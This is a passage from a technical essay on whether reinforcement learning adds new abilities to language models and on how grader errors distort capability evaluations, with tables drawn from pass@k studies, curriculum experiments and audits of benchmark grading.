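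The two studies also have different baselines. The network model learned nothing from hard puzzles alone, so adding others could only help. The model in the other study was already learning from hard problems alone, so adding easy ones could reduce its gains. The easy problems did reduce them, but even with 256 in the mixture, the model's score on the hard problems rose from 0.6% before training to 8.2% after. The easy problems also raised its AIME score from 49.6% to 57.2%.

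The size of the jump in difficulty may matter too. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trained models to multiply whole numbers with different numbers of digits. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it was trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training mixture included every length from three to nine digits, the model mastered one length after another, and its accuracy on nine-digit numbers rose well above zero. That accuracy stayed at zero throughout training when the mixture included only three-, six- and nine-digit numbers.

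Their theory explains this as a relay, in which training on one problem prepares the model for a slightly longer one. The model almost never solves a long problem until it can do each step quite reliably. Training on a slightly shorter problem can make the steps reliable enough before the model masters that problem and stops learning from it. If the next problem is much longer, the model stops learning from the shorter one before its steps are reliable enough for the longer one, and training stalls.

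This fits the network puzzle, where the easiest versions didn't help by themselves. It is less clear that it explains the competition problems. Huang and colleagues varied only the length of the task, and they point out that a hard real-world problem may need rare skills that no easier problem teaches.

Evaluators can often find easier problems related to an open conjecture, such as special cases of a conjecture about all whole numbers, or solved conjectures in the same area. They can't check whether the increases in difficulty leading up to the open conjecture are small enough, because nobody knows what settling it requires. It would be sensible to include all the available related problems, as Prakash and Buvanesh recommend, but to track successes on the hardest ones separately, since the average score can rise while results on those get worse.

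### Suggested strategies

A model may keep failing because it tries the same approach every time. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds the name of a technique to the prompt, such as "Pythagorean theorem" or "generating functions". A small, inexpensive model, GPT-4o mini, suggests two techniques for each problem, and nobody checks their quality. Each rollout gets one of the two at random, or none.

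The suggestions don't all have to be good. Suppose a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and one technique in a list of ten would raise this to once in 1,000. If each rollout gets a random technique from the list, the model succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, ten times as often as before.

The model gets no suggestions during the test, so training also makes its successful answers more likely when the prompt contains only the problem. With eight rollouts per problem, the method averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests. Ordinary RL averaged 45.4% with eight rollouts and 48.7% with 32, and it used about five times as many tokens in the second case. Random suggestions also worked better than always giving the best-ranked one, so the benefit probably comes mostly from variety.

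But these results are better evidence that suggestions make training more efficient than that they help a model reach its first success. The training problems came from DAPO-MATH-17K, and the model could probably solve some of them already. On the test with the lowest scores, training with suggestions raised the model's score from 3.6% to 5.3%, while ordinary RL with 32 rollouts reached 5.8%.

For tasks beyond human ability, a list of techniques is easy to get and reveals far less than the first steps of a solution would. But the list may not include what the task needs. People have presumably tried the well-known techniques on any famous conjecture, so unusual combinations of them might be the most useful suggestions. Suggestions from human experts would also steer the model towards human strategies.

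### Self-play and search

A program that plays against itself can learn without being given solutions or suggestions. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves. Even when both players are equally weak, one of them wins fairly often, so rewards weren't rare even at the start. The opponent then improved at the same rate as the learner, so the tasks became gradually harder without anyone having to design them.

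AlphaZero also searched before each move, looking ahead through many possible continuations and using a neural network to choose which ones to examine. The search usually found better moves than the network would have picked by itself. During training, the network learned to pick those moves directly, which made the next search better. After a few hours of training, AlphaZero could beat Stockfish, a chess program already far stronger than any person.

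The grader here is the rules of the game, which identify the winner however well the two sides play. Lean is a similarly reliable grader for proofs of an open conjecture, but there is no opponent to supply problems of the right difficulty. For very hard problems, AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, generated many variants of the problem and trained on those. It solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. People can solve these problems too, but the method requires only that some variants are easy enough for the system to solve and close enough to the original to help.

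Search can also work without training the model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with a working program and a function that scores it. A language model proposes changes to the program, the function scores each new version, and the best versions go into an archive that the model builds on. The archive works much as it does in Go-Explore, but it holds programs instead of game states. AlphaEvolve found a program that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

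AlphaEvolve mostly avoids the problem of the first success. Every working program gets a score, so the search can always build on small improvements. This suits problems where the aim is to make some quantity larger or smaller. It helps much less with proving a conjecture, where every failed attempt scores zero.

In January 2026, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere combined this kind of search with RL in a method called TTT-Discover, which keeps training the model on the one problem it is trying to solve. Using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, they reported a new best bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem. Nobody could have demonstrated the answer, so this is close to what an evaluator of superhuman abilities would want to do. But here too the reward was a number that could improve gradually.

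A search that tries thousands of candidates will find any mistake in the scoring function that gives bad solutions high scores, so the function has to stay accurate on solutions unlike anything people have produced. A computer can check results exactly for matrix multiplication, but no quick and reliable check exists for a research plan or a new drug.

The table lists the inputs each method needs. Only a few of them are readily available for a task that nobody can do.

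| Method | What it needs | Is this available when nobody can do the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from part of a solution | A correct solution, or at least a correct opening | No, except on related tasks that people have solved |
| Returning to saved states | An environment that can be restored, and a way to tell which states are new | Often for games and software; harder for proofs |
| Starting close to the goal | A known goal, and a simulator that can produce states near it | Sometimes in robotics; rarely in mathematics |
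| Partial credit from a judge | A reference solution and a capable judge | No, except on related tasks that people have solved |
| Partial credit from separate tests | Tests that an attempt can pass one at a time | Sometimes for software |
| Easier versions of the task | A ladder of related tasks with small enough steps | Often in part, but nobody can check the last step |
| Suggested strategies | A list of techniques, one of which helps | Yes, but the list may lack the right technique |
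| Self-play | A two-sided task, and rules that settle who won | Mostly for games |
| Evolutionary search | A working first attempt, and a graded score that stays accurate beyond human level | For some problems in mathematics and computing |

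## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only strengthens existing ones

Sampling a model many times is much simpler than training it, so evaluators would like to know whether sampling can replace RL. Suppose a model fails all 10,000 attempts at a task. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, training probably won't help, and the evaluator can skip it. But if RL can add abilities that the starting model lacks, a trained model might still succeed, and the 10,000 failures are much weaker evidence that the model can't learn the task.

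Reinforcement learning strengthens an existing ability if the starting model can already succeed within a practical number of attempts, and adds a new one if it can't. Li and Liu distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one in the same way. The number of attempts has to be limited because, with unlimited attempts, the starting model would eventually write every proof.

### The case that RL adds nothing new

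The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they took open models that other groups had trained with RL and compared their pass@k with that of the starting models. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six tests ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. The largest *k* was 128 on most of these tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures.

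The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

The trained models also solved few problems that the starting models couldn't. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that its starting model had solved.

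Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using RL on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows results on 821 similar problems that they had held back and on MATH500, a separate, easier test.

| Training steps | Held-back problems, pass@1 | Held-back problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
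| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

They conclude that the starting model limits what current RL can reach. If so, an evaluator can get a safe upper bound on the trained model's performance by sampling the starting model many times. The bound is loose, since the trained model scores 28% with one attempt and the starting model scores 69% with 256. Of the methods they tried, only distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, raised success rates at every number of attempts. Distillation doesn't help much with a task beyond human ability if no stronger model can do it either.

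The last column doesn't quite fit the paper's claim that starting models consistently outperform trained ones at large *k*. With 256 attempts per problem on MATH500, the model trained for 150 steps still solved more problems than the starting model, and so did models trained with five other RL algorithms. The lead was only about five problems out of 500, and the starting model may overtake them at a larger *k*.

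Yue and colleagues also measured how well the starting model predicted each token of the trained model's answers, and found the answers quite typical of what the starting model would write. This is weak evidence because they used only two problems and because an answer can be predictable at every token but still very unlikely as a whole. If the starting model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1/1.2, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-79}$. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all the correct answers, which this measurement doesn't estimate.

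### How the curves can cross

A test's pass@k is an average over its problems, and the number of attempts, k, changes which problems affect it most. Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves each of them 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 7% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
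| 1 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 34.3% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 49.5% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 50.0% |

The average success rate has more than tripled, but the trained model can now solve only one of the two problems. With 256 attempts, the starting model would probably have solved that problem anyway, so the improvement from 1% to 7% hardly matters compared with losing the ability to solve the other problem.

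Real models show the same pattern. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) describes two AIME problems that a starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

Yang's explanation is that training makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. This helps if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, the model may stop finding the correct one. On problems that two models could no longer solve after training, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the attempts, compared with about a third on similar problems they could still solve. On one such problem, the trained model found the correction it needed, abandoned it, and gave the same wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts.

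An evaluator who tests only the trained model can therefore get a false negative that more sampling won't fix. In another of Yang's comparisons, a trained model failed all 256 attempts at 22 problems that its starting model had solved at least once. The trained model still hadn't solved 13 of them after 4,352 attempts each.

### Guessed answers

The starting models' lead at large *k* might come partly from lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time. Models don't guess every number equally often, but a model that often gets close to the answer could do better than 64%.

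Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the starting model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. They also checked AIME 2024, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, and found that the starting model had a valid solution to five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six.

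These are small numbers, and the checks may have been lenient. Yue and colleagues present the starting model's answer to a problem about the residents of a town as an example of correct reasoning. The final calculation uses the right method, but the model writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the model still gets the correct answer of 73.

Programming provides better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The curves also crossed on programming problems, so guessing can't explain the whole result.

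### How many of the crossings are real

A visible crossing can also be due to chance, since it may depend on a few problems. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the book that describes the failed software-repair runs, Verma reports another crossing and states flatly that RL does not expand what a model can do. Training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem.

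Yang uses a stricter test, which counts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some *k* and clearly behind at a larger one, after allowing for chance across the whole curve. He retested nine trained models on 1,000 problems, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves for those four all crossed visibly, but only one passed the test, and it failed after a correction for the number of models tested.

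The other crossings may still be real. For one of the nine models, Yang estimates that his test would detect a real loss of the expected size only about a fifth of the time, even with 256 attempts at each of the 1,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts at the same ones.

The token limit can also change the result. In one comparison, shorter limits held back the starting model more than the trained version. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt, the starting model reached the limit in 31% of its attempts and the trained version in 12%, and their curves didn't cross. The curves crossed at 16,000 tokens, but not convincingly, and at 32,000 the crossing passed Yang's test.

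For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 new competition problems and gave each model 128 attempts at each problem, with the 32,000-token limit. The last column can be derived from his other figures.

| Trained model | pass@1 before and after RL | Problems only the starting model solved | Problems only the trained model solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% → 68% | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% → 72% | 33 | 11 |
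| AceReason-7B | 74% → 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% → 78% | 22 | 21 |

The two smaller trained models are clearly overtaken by their starting models somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. The two larger ones show no convincing loss, and AceReason stays ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts *k*. The starting model therefore does not always lead at large *k*.

### Longer training

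Yue and colleagues mostly studied short training runs and left open whether much more RL would change the result. Liu and colleagues, who built ProRL in 2025, argued that long training on many kinds of task can extend what a model can solve. Yang's retest doesn't support this for competition mathematics, where ProRL lost three times as many problems as it gained. He also tested ProRL on programming, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and found no convincing loss. ProRL's training covered other subjects that Yang didn't test, so his results count against only part of the claim.

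Some of the 11 newly solved problems may not reflect new abilities either, because the starting model can by chance fail all 128 attempts at a problem it rarely solves. Chance may also explain some of the 33 lost problems, although Yang's larger samples show that some losses persist.

Public models differ in many ways besides the length of their training, so Yang also trained several models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. He compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, using 3,000 new problems and up to 4,096 attempts. The starting model overtook all four RL models after about 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems ahead of them, though only one of the four crossings passed his strict test. The supervised model finished 24 problems ahead of the starting model. The comparison between methods isn't fair, because only the supervised model learned from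 worked solutions, but the result fits the earlier finding that demonstrations can expand the set of problems a model can solve where RL doesn't.

### Why ordinary training loses variety

A June 2026 study gives a reason for the losses that doesn't depend on RL being unable to teach anything. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame training that continues on problems the model can already solve. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from a grader such as an answer key or a set of tests.)

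If one of eight rollouts on a problem succeeds during training, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around one in eight, and a model with that rate almost never fails 256 times in a row. Further training on the problem therefore can't noticeably raise pass@256 on that problem, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which may reduce its success on other problems.

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but also a 92% chance of failing every attempt in a training group of eight. Ordinary RL gets no learning signal from a group with eight failures, so its updates come from problems where the model needs less help.

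Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on a set of competition problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that it had initially failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

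They also tried training only on problems where all eight attempts in the current group had failed, penalizing those attempts. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder tests, which they take as evidence that RL can extend what a model can solve. But a problem that a model fails eight times may well have been solvable in 256 attempts before training, so the training may only have made rare successes more common.

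The experiment is better evidence that the loss of variety can be avoided. The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, puts most of the training weight on problems with few or no successes. On OlympiadBench, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%, while one form of ordinary RL lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On AIME 2025, it raised the number of problems solved within 256 attempts from 16 to 19 out of 30. These results come from one set of training problems and models with about seven billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

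### Long tasks

Even if RL teaches a model no new steps, it can make the model more reliable at the steps it already knows, and on a long task this can matter more than anything the pass@k experiments measured. Suppose again that any mistake makes the whole task fail. The starting model gets each step right 70% of the time, and training raises this to 99%.

| Steps in the task | Success rate at 70% per step | Success rate at 99% per step |
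|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,250 | 82% |
| 40 | 1 in 1.6 million | 67% |
| 100 | 1 in 3,000 trillion | 37% |

On a twenty-step task, an evaluator who samples the starting model 1,000 times has a 45% chance of seeing no success. On a forty-step task, they will almost certainly see none, while the trained model would succeed two times out of three. Nobody could match that by sampling the starting model at any realistic cost, so for practical purposes the training has created an ability.

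The extra reliability has to come from practice on shorter tasks that use the same steps, as it did for the models that learned to multiply long numbers.

Making individual steps more reliable only extends what the model could already do, so it can't make up for a step that the model almost never gets right. If nineteen steps of a proof are routine but the twentieth needs an idea that the model has once in a billion attempts, a model that does the other nineteen perfectly will still succeed only once in a billion attempts. But many worrying tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, might consist mostly of steps that the model can already do some of the time.

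An evaluator who knows the steps of a task could therefore sample the starting model on each one separately. If the model sometimes succeeds at every step, its failures on the whole task are weak evidence that RL would fail. If it always fails at a particular step, that is stronger evidence. This test doesn't work for an open conjecture, because nobody knows the steps.

### Combining skills

Performing individual steps reliably helps little if the model can't combine them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RL on solvable parts of a task can produce complex solutions that the starting model lacked. Other studies have found that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of training tasks.

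Training a model on skills separately often doesn't teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, RL produced strong gains on individual skills, but these didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined them. Accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of strategy from those in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on separate skills with training on combined tasks about data structures, and also finds that models need the combined tasks to learn how skills fit together.

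Training on small combinations can help with larger ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first, then tests them on chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training, compared with 40% after RL on the separate problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. RL improved the model's results with more numbers than it had trained on and with calculations arranged in ways it hadn't seen, although some arrangements stayed difficult.

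It is less clear whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has never seen combined. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL helped a model solve longer chains of calculations only if the model's earlier supervised training had included a few two-part chains. Without them, RL on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part. According to the paper, this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that RL could teach a model to combine skills it already had. The starting success rate might explain the difference, since RL has nothing to reward if a model never joins two parts correctly.

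These results show that RL can improve a model on tasks outside its training set. They are weaker evidence that RL lets a model solve problems the starting model couldn't solve with heavy sampling. *Composition-RL*, for example, reports average accuracy over eight attempts, and a starting model with a low average might still solve many of the same chains at least once in 1,000 attempts.

### What both sides now accept

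Both sides agree that RL makes existing successes much more frequent, and that much of the improvement in single-attempt scores comes from this. They also agree that ordinary RL can reduce the variety of a model's outputs, and that it needs successes to start from. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that if the starting model can't produce any correct answers, no algorithm in the usual family can make progress. In practice the success rate is rarely exactly zero, so the harder cases are those discussed earlier, where successes are very rare.

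Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new ability, since the same results can be described as expansion or as sharpening. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through RL on school word problems. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. By Yue and colleagues' test, the gain in pass@256 is a small expansion. Bangera and Gupta read it as sharpening, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems before training, and training did not make its internal signals better at distinguishing sound reasoning from mistakes.

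An evaluator has to decide which model to sample, but doesn't have to settle the argument over words. The starting model solved 33 of Yang's problems that the trained DeepScaleR didn't, and DeepScaleR solved 12 that the starting model didn't. If both models are available, it is therefore safest to sample both and count a problem as solved if either solves it.

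## What happens when the grader cannot recognise correct work

Counting the problems a model solves only works if the grader can tell which attempts succeeded. Graders accept some wrong attempts and reject some correct ones. These mistakes can ruin a result even if the model hasn't learned to exploit them, and they matter more the rarer success is.

### The share of accepted attempts that are correct

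Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that it accepts a correct attempt. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, then a fraction *ps* of all attempts are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. So

$$\text{share of accepted attempts that are correct} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

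When correct attempts are rare, a grader that seems fairly good can still accept mostly wrong ones. Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Out of 10,000 attempts, 10 are correct, and the grader accepts 9 of them. It also accepts about 100 of the 9,990 wrong attempts, so only about 8% of the attempts it accepts are correct.

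| Success rate *p* | Share of accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 48% |
| 0.001 | 8% |
| 0.000001 | 0.009% |

Better sensitivity hardly helps. At a success rate of 0.001, a grader that accepted every correct attempt would raise the share of accepted attempts that are correct to only 9%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.0001 would raise it to 90%. The false-positive rate generally has to be well below the success rate, which is hard to check when success is very rare. A grader that accepts one in a thousand wrong attempts still has a 37% chance of rejecting all 1,000 wrong attempts in a test.

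An evaluator who only counts accepted attempts would learn almost nothing in this example, because the grader would accept about 11 of 1,000 attempts from this model and about 10 of 1,000 from a model that can't do the task. The grader is still useful as a filter, because an expert could check the 109 attempts it accepts out of 10,000 much more easily than all 10,000.

A second grader with the same error rates would raise the share from 8% to 89% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but they often aren't. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

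A majority vote can make things worse. Iyengar shows that this happens when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. The judges met this condition on the competition problems but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

### A ceiling on repeated sampling

Suppose an evaluator samples *n* attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Let *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* be the probability that the grader accepts an attempt. By Iyengar's formula, the chance of submitting a correct attempt is

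$$\frac{ps}{q}\left(1 - (1-q)^n\right).$$

The term in brackets is the chance that the grader accepts at least one sample, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows. The fraction in front is the share from the worked example, which more sampling doesn't change.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the submitted one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.5% |
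| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.3% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling on real programming benchmarks. They sampled programs until one passed the standard tests for a task, then ran it on a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. When they also subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The models are now old, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to newer ones too.

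In Iyengar's later results, tests accept a larger share of *wrong* programs when a stronger model writes them. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong. Both results can be true because the stronger model makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch. Suppose a weak model solves 20 tasks out of 100 and the tests pass 5% of its wrong programs. Then 4 of its 24 accepted programs are wrong, or 17%. If a strong model solves 80 tasks and the tests pass 10% of its wrong programs, 2 of its 82 accepted programs are wrong, or about 2%.

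A grader that cannot recognise correct work is a problem on tasks beyond human ability, where even a very strong model rarely succeeds. The grader must then judge many convincing mistakes, and its error rate will probably be higher than the one measured on a weaker model's attempts.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

In one respect, reinforcement learning copes with a bad grader better than repeated sampling does. With a grader that makes errors at random, the model's average reward on a problem is *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*. Training follows the gradient of this reward, which is

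$$\nabla\left[f + (s-f)p\right] = (s-f)\,\nabla p.$$

In the worked example, *s* − *f* is 0.89, so the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect grader and is only 11% smaller. This holds even though 92% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. The grader accepts every kind of wrong attempt at the same rate, so over many rollouts the undeserved rewards don't favour any one kind.

The difference *s* − *f* is called Youden's index, or *J*. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, the model being trained improves if *J* is positive, drifts if *J* is zero, and gets worse if *J* is negative. As long as *J* is positive, random grading errors slow training down but don't change where it ends. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the grading of Python tasks, a model with three billion parameters improved or got worse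 roughly as predicted.

The slowdown is greater when success is rare. Most training recipes divide the advantages by the spread of the group's scores, which gives rare successes extra weight. False acceptances increase the spread, which removes much of that extra weight. By Rad and colleagues' equations, learning in the worked example would be about 3.7 times slower than with a perfect grader.

That figure is still an average over many rollouts. In a group of eight, the grader usually accepts nothing, and about 11 in 12 of the attempts it does accept are wrong. Individual updates therefore mostly push the model towards wrong answers, and the push towards correct ones appears only over a very long run. An evaluator with a limited budget may stop before then and conclude that the model can't learn the task.

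In experiments, models have tolerated more grading errors than this, but most of those experiments started from much higher success rates. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions for Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. It learned nothing when they reversed half of the rewards, where *J* is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

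MATH-500 is also a poor test for this family of models, because a rising score doesn't show that the grader can recognise correct work. In another experiment in the survey, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why, but the model may have memorised many of the problems. When given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model.

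### Errors that follow a pattern

Real graders rarely make purely random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) tested a grader whose errors depended on the format of the answer. It rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats, such as decimals, but only 5% in others, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers in any format. The grader therefore accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones in every format (*J* was positive), and the theory for random errors predicts that the model would still learn, but more slowly. However, the average score of a small mathematics model fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% afterwards.

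Cai and colleagues could largely repair this. If the error rates are known, replacing each score *r* by

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

gives the right score on average. With this correction, the model reached 31.2%, and a related method reached 31.9%. But the correction doesn't identify which accepted attempts are wrong, so it can't help an evaluator pick one out. Estimating the error rates also takes a more reliable grader, which may not exist for a task that nobody can do.

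The same study also compared two real graders, a program that checks the final answer against a key and a language-model judge. Training with the answer checker raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 25.2% to 41.1%, but training with the judge raised it only to 29.6%. A three-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the answer checker and fell to 8.7% with the judge.

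Systematic grading errors can also be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tests that miss some bugs. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of rewards going to wrong programs did not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points and changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The training reward overstated progress, but the model didn't learn to write worse programs.

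### Graders that reject correct work

If a grader rejects correct work at random, the first reward takes longer to arrive, but more attempts make up for the rejections. When a fraction *p* of attempts are correct and the grader accepts a fraction *s* of those, the rate of accepted successes is *ps* instead of *p*. A grader that rejects half of all correct attempts therefore doubles the average wait for the first reward.

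If a grader rejects every correct attempt at a problem, making more attempts doesn't help. Stroebl and colleagues thought this could happen in principle but weren't sure that it did in practice. Audits of two well-known tests have since shown that faulty grading can be common.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 software-repair problems from SWE-bench. The audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer can fix a bug in several ways, and a test written around one fix may fail another that works just as well. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, so passing isn't always good evidence of ability either.

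OpenAI picked out the problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500, but they make up a growing share of the remaining failures as models improve. If a model solves 95% of the sound problems and fails all the flawed ones, about four fifths of its failures are caused by flawed tests. An evaluator who looked only at the score would think that the model was still some way from mastering the benchmark.

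FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, uses answers that a program can check. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Some of these errors may not have affected the grading. But where the answer key is wrong, the program rejects correct solutions no matter how often the model finds them. Experts wrote these problems and had known answers for them, so an evaluator can expect at least as much trouble with harder problems.

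Formatting differences also cause graders to reject many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct, often written in a different notation or language. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were equivalent to the key. Evaluators can fix most of these errors once they notice them. A model judge without a reference answer rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. This is more worrying than the formatting errors because people would most want the judge to grade the hardest problems.

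### Which graders hold up beyond human ability

A grader is useful for tasks beyond human ability if it can recognise a correct attempt without anyone having to produce one first. By this standard, the main kinds of grader rank roughly as follows, from most to least dependable.

| Grader | What people have to supply | Main weakness beyond human ability |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal statement of the problem | The statement may not mean what they intended |
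| Measured physical or computational outcome | A measurement of what they care about | The measurement may miss something important |
| Answer key | The right answer | Nobody has the answer to an unsolved problem |
| Expert judgement | Experts who can follow the work | Experts may miss mistakes in work they can't follow |
| Model judge | Another model and instructions | Nobody can easily tell when the judge is wrong |

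**Proof checkers** such as Lean apply the same mechanical steps to a proof whether or not a person could have written it. However, the statement to be proved can still be faulty. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. People can find such faults without understanding the proofs, but they have to check the statements themselves.

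Measured outcomes can be almost as good. A computer can time a program, and a laboratory can test whether a molecule binds to its target, without anyone knowing how the model came up with either. But the program may be fast only on the inputs in the test, and the molecule may be poisonous. Ordinary programming tests are closer to answer keys, because somebody had to decide what the right output was. They can also miss errors. Expanding one set of tests 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 29%.

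Grading against an answer key takes little compute, and the grades are hard to dispute when the key is right. In one comparison in the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. But somebody normally has to solve the problem before there can be a key. Exceptions include multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors of the result.

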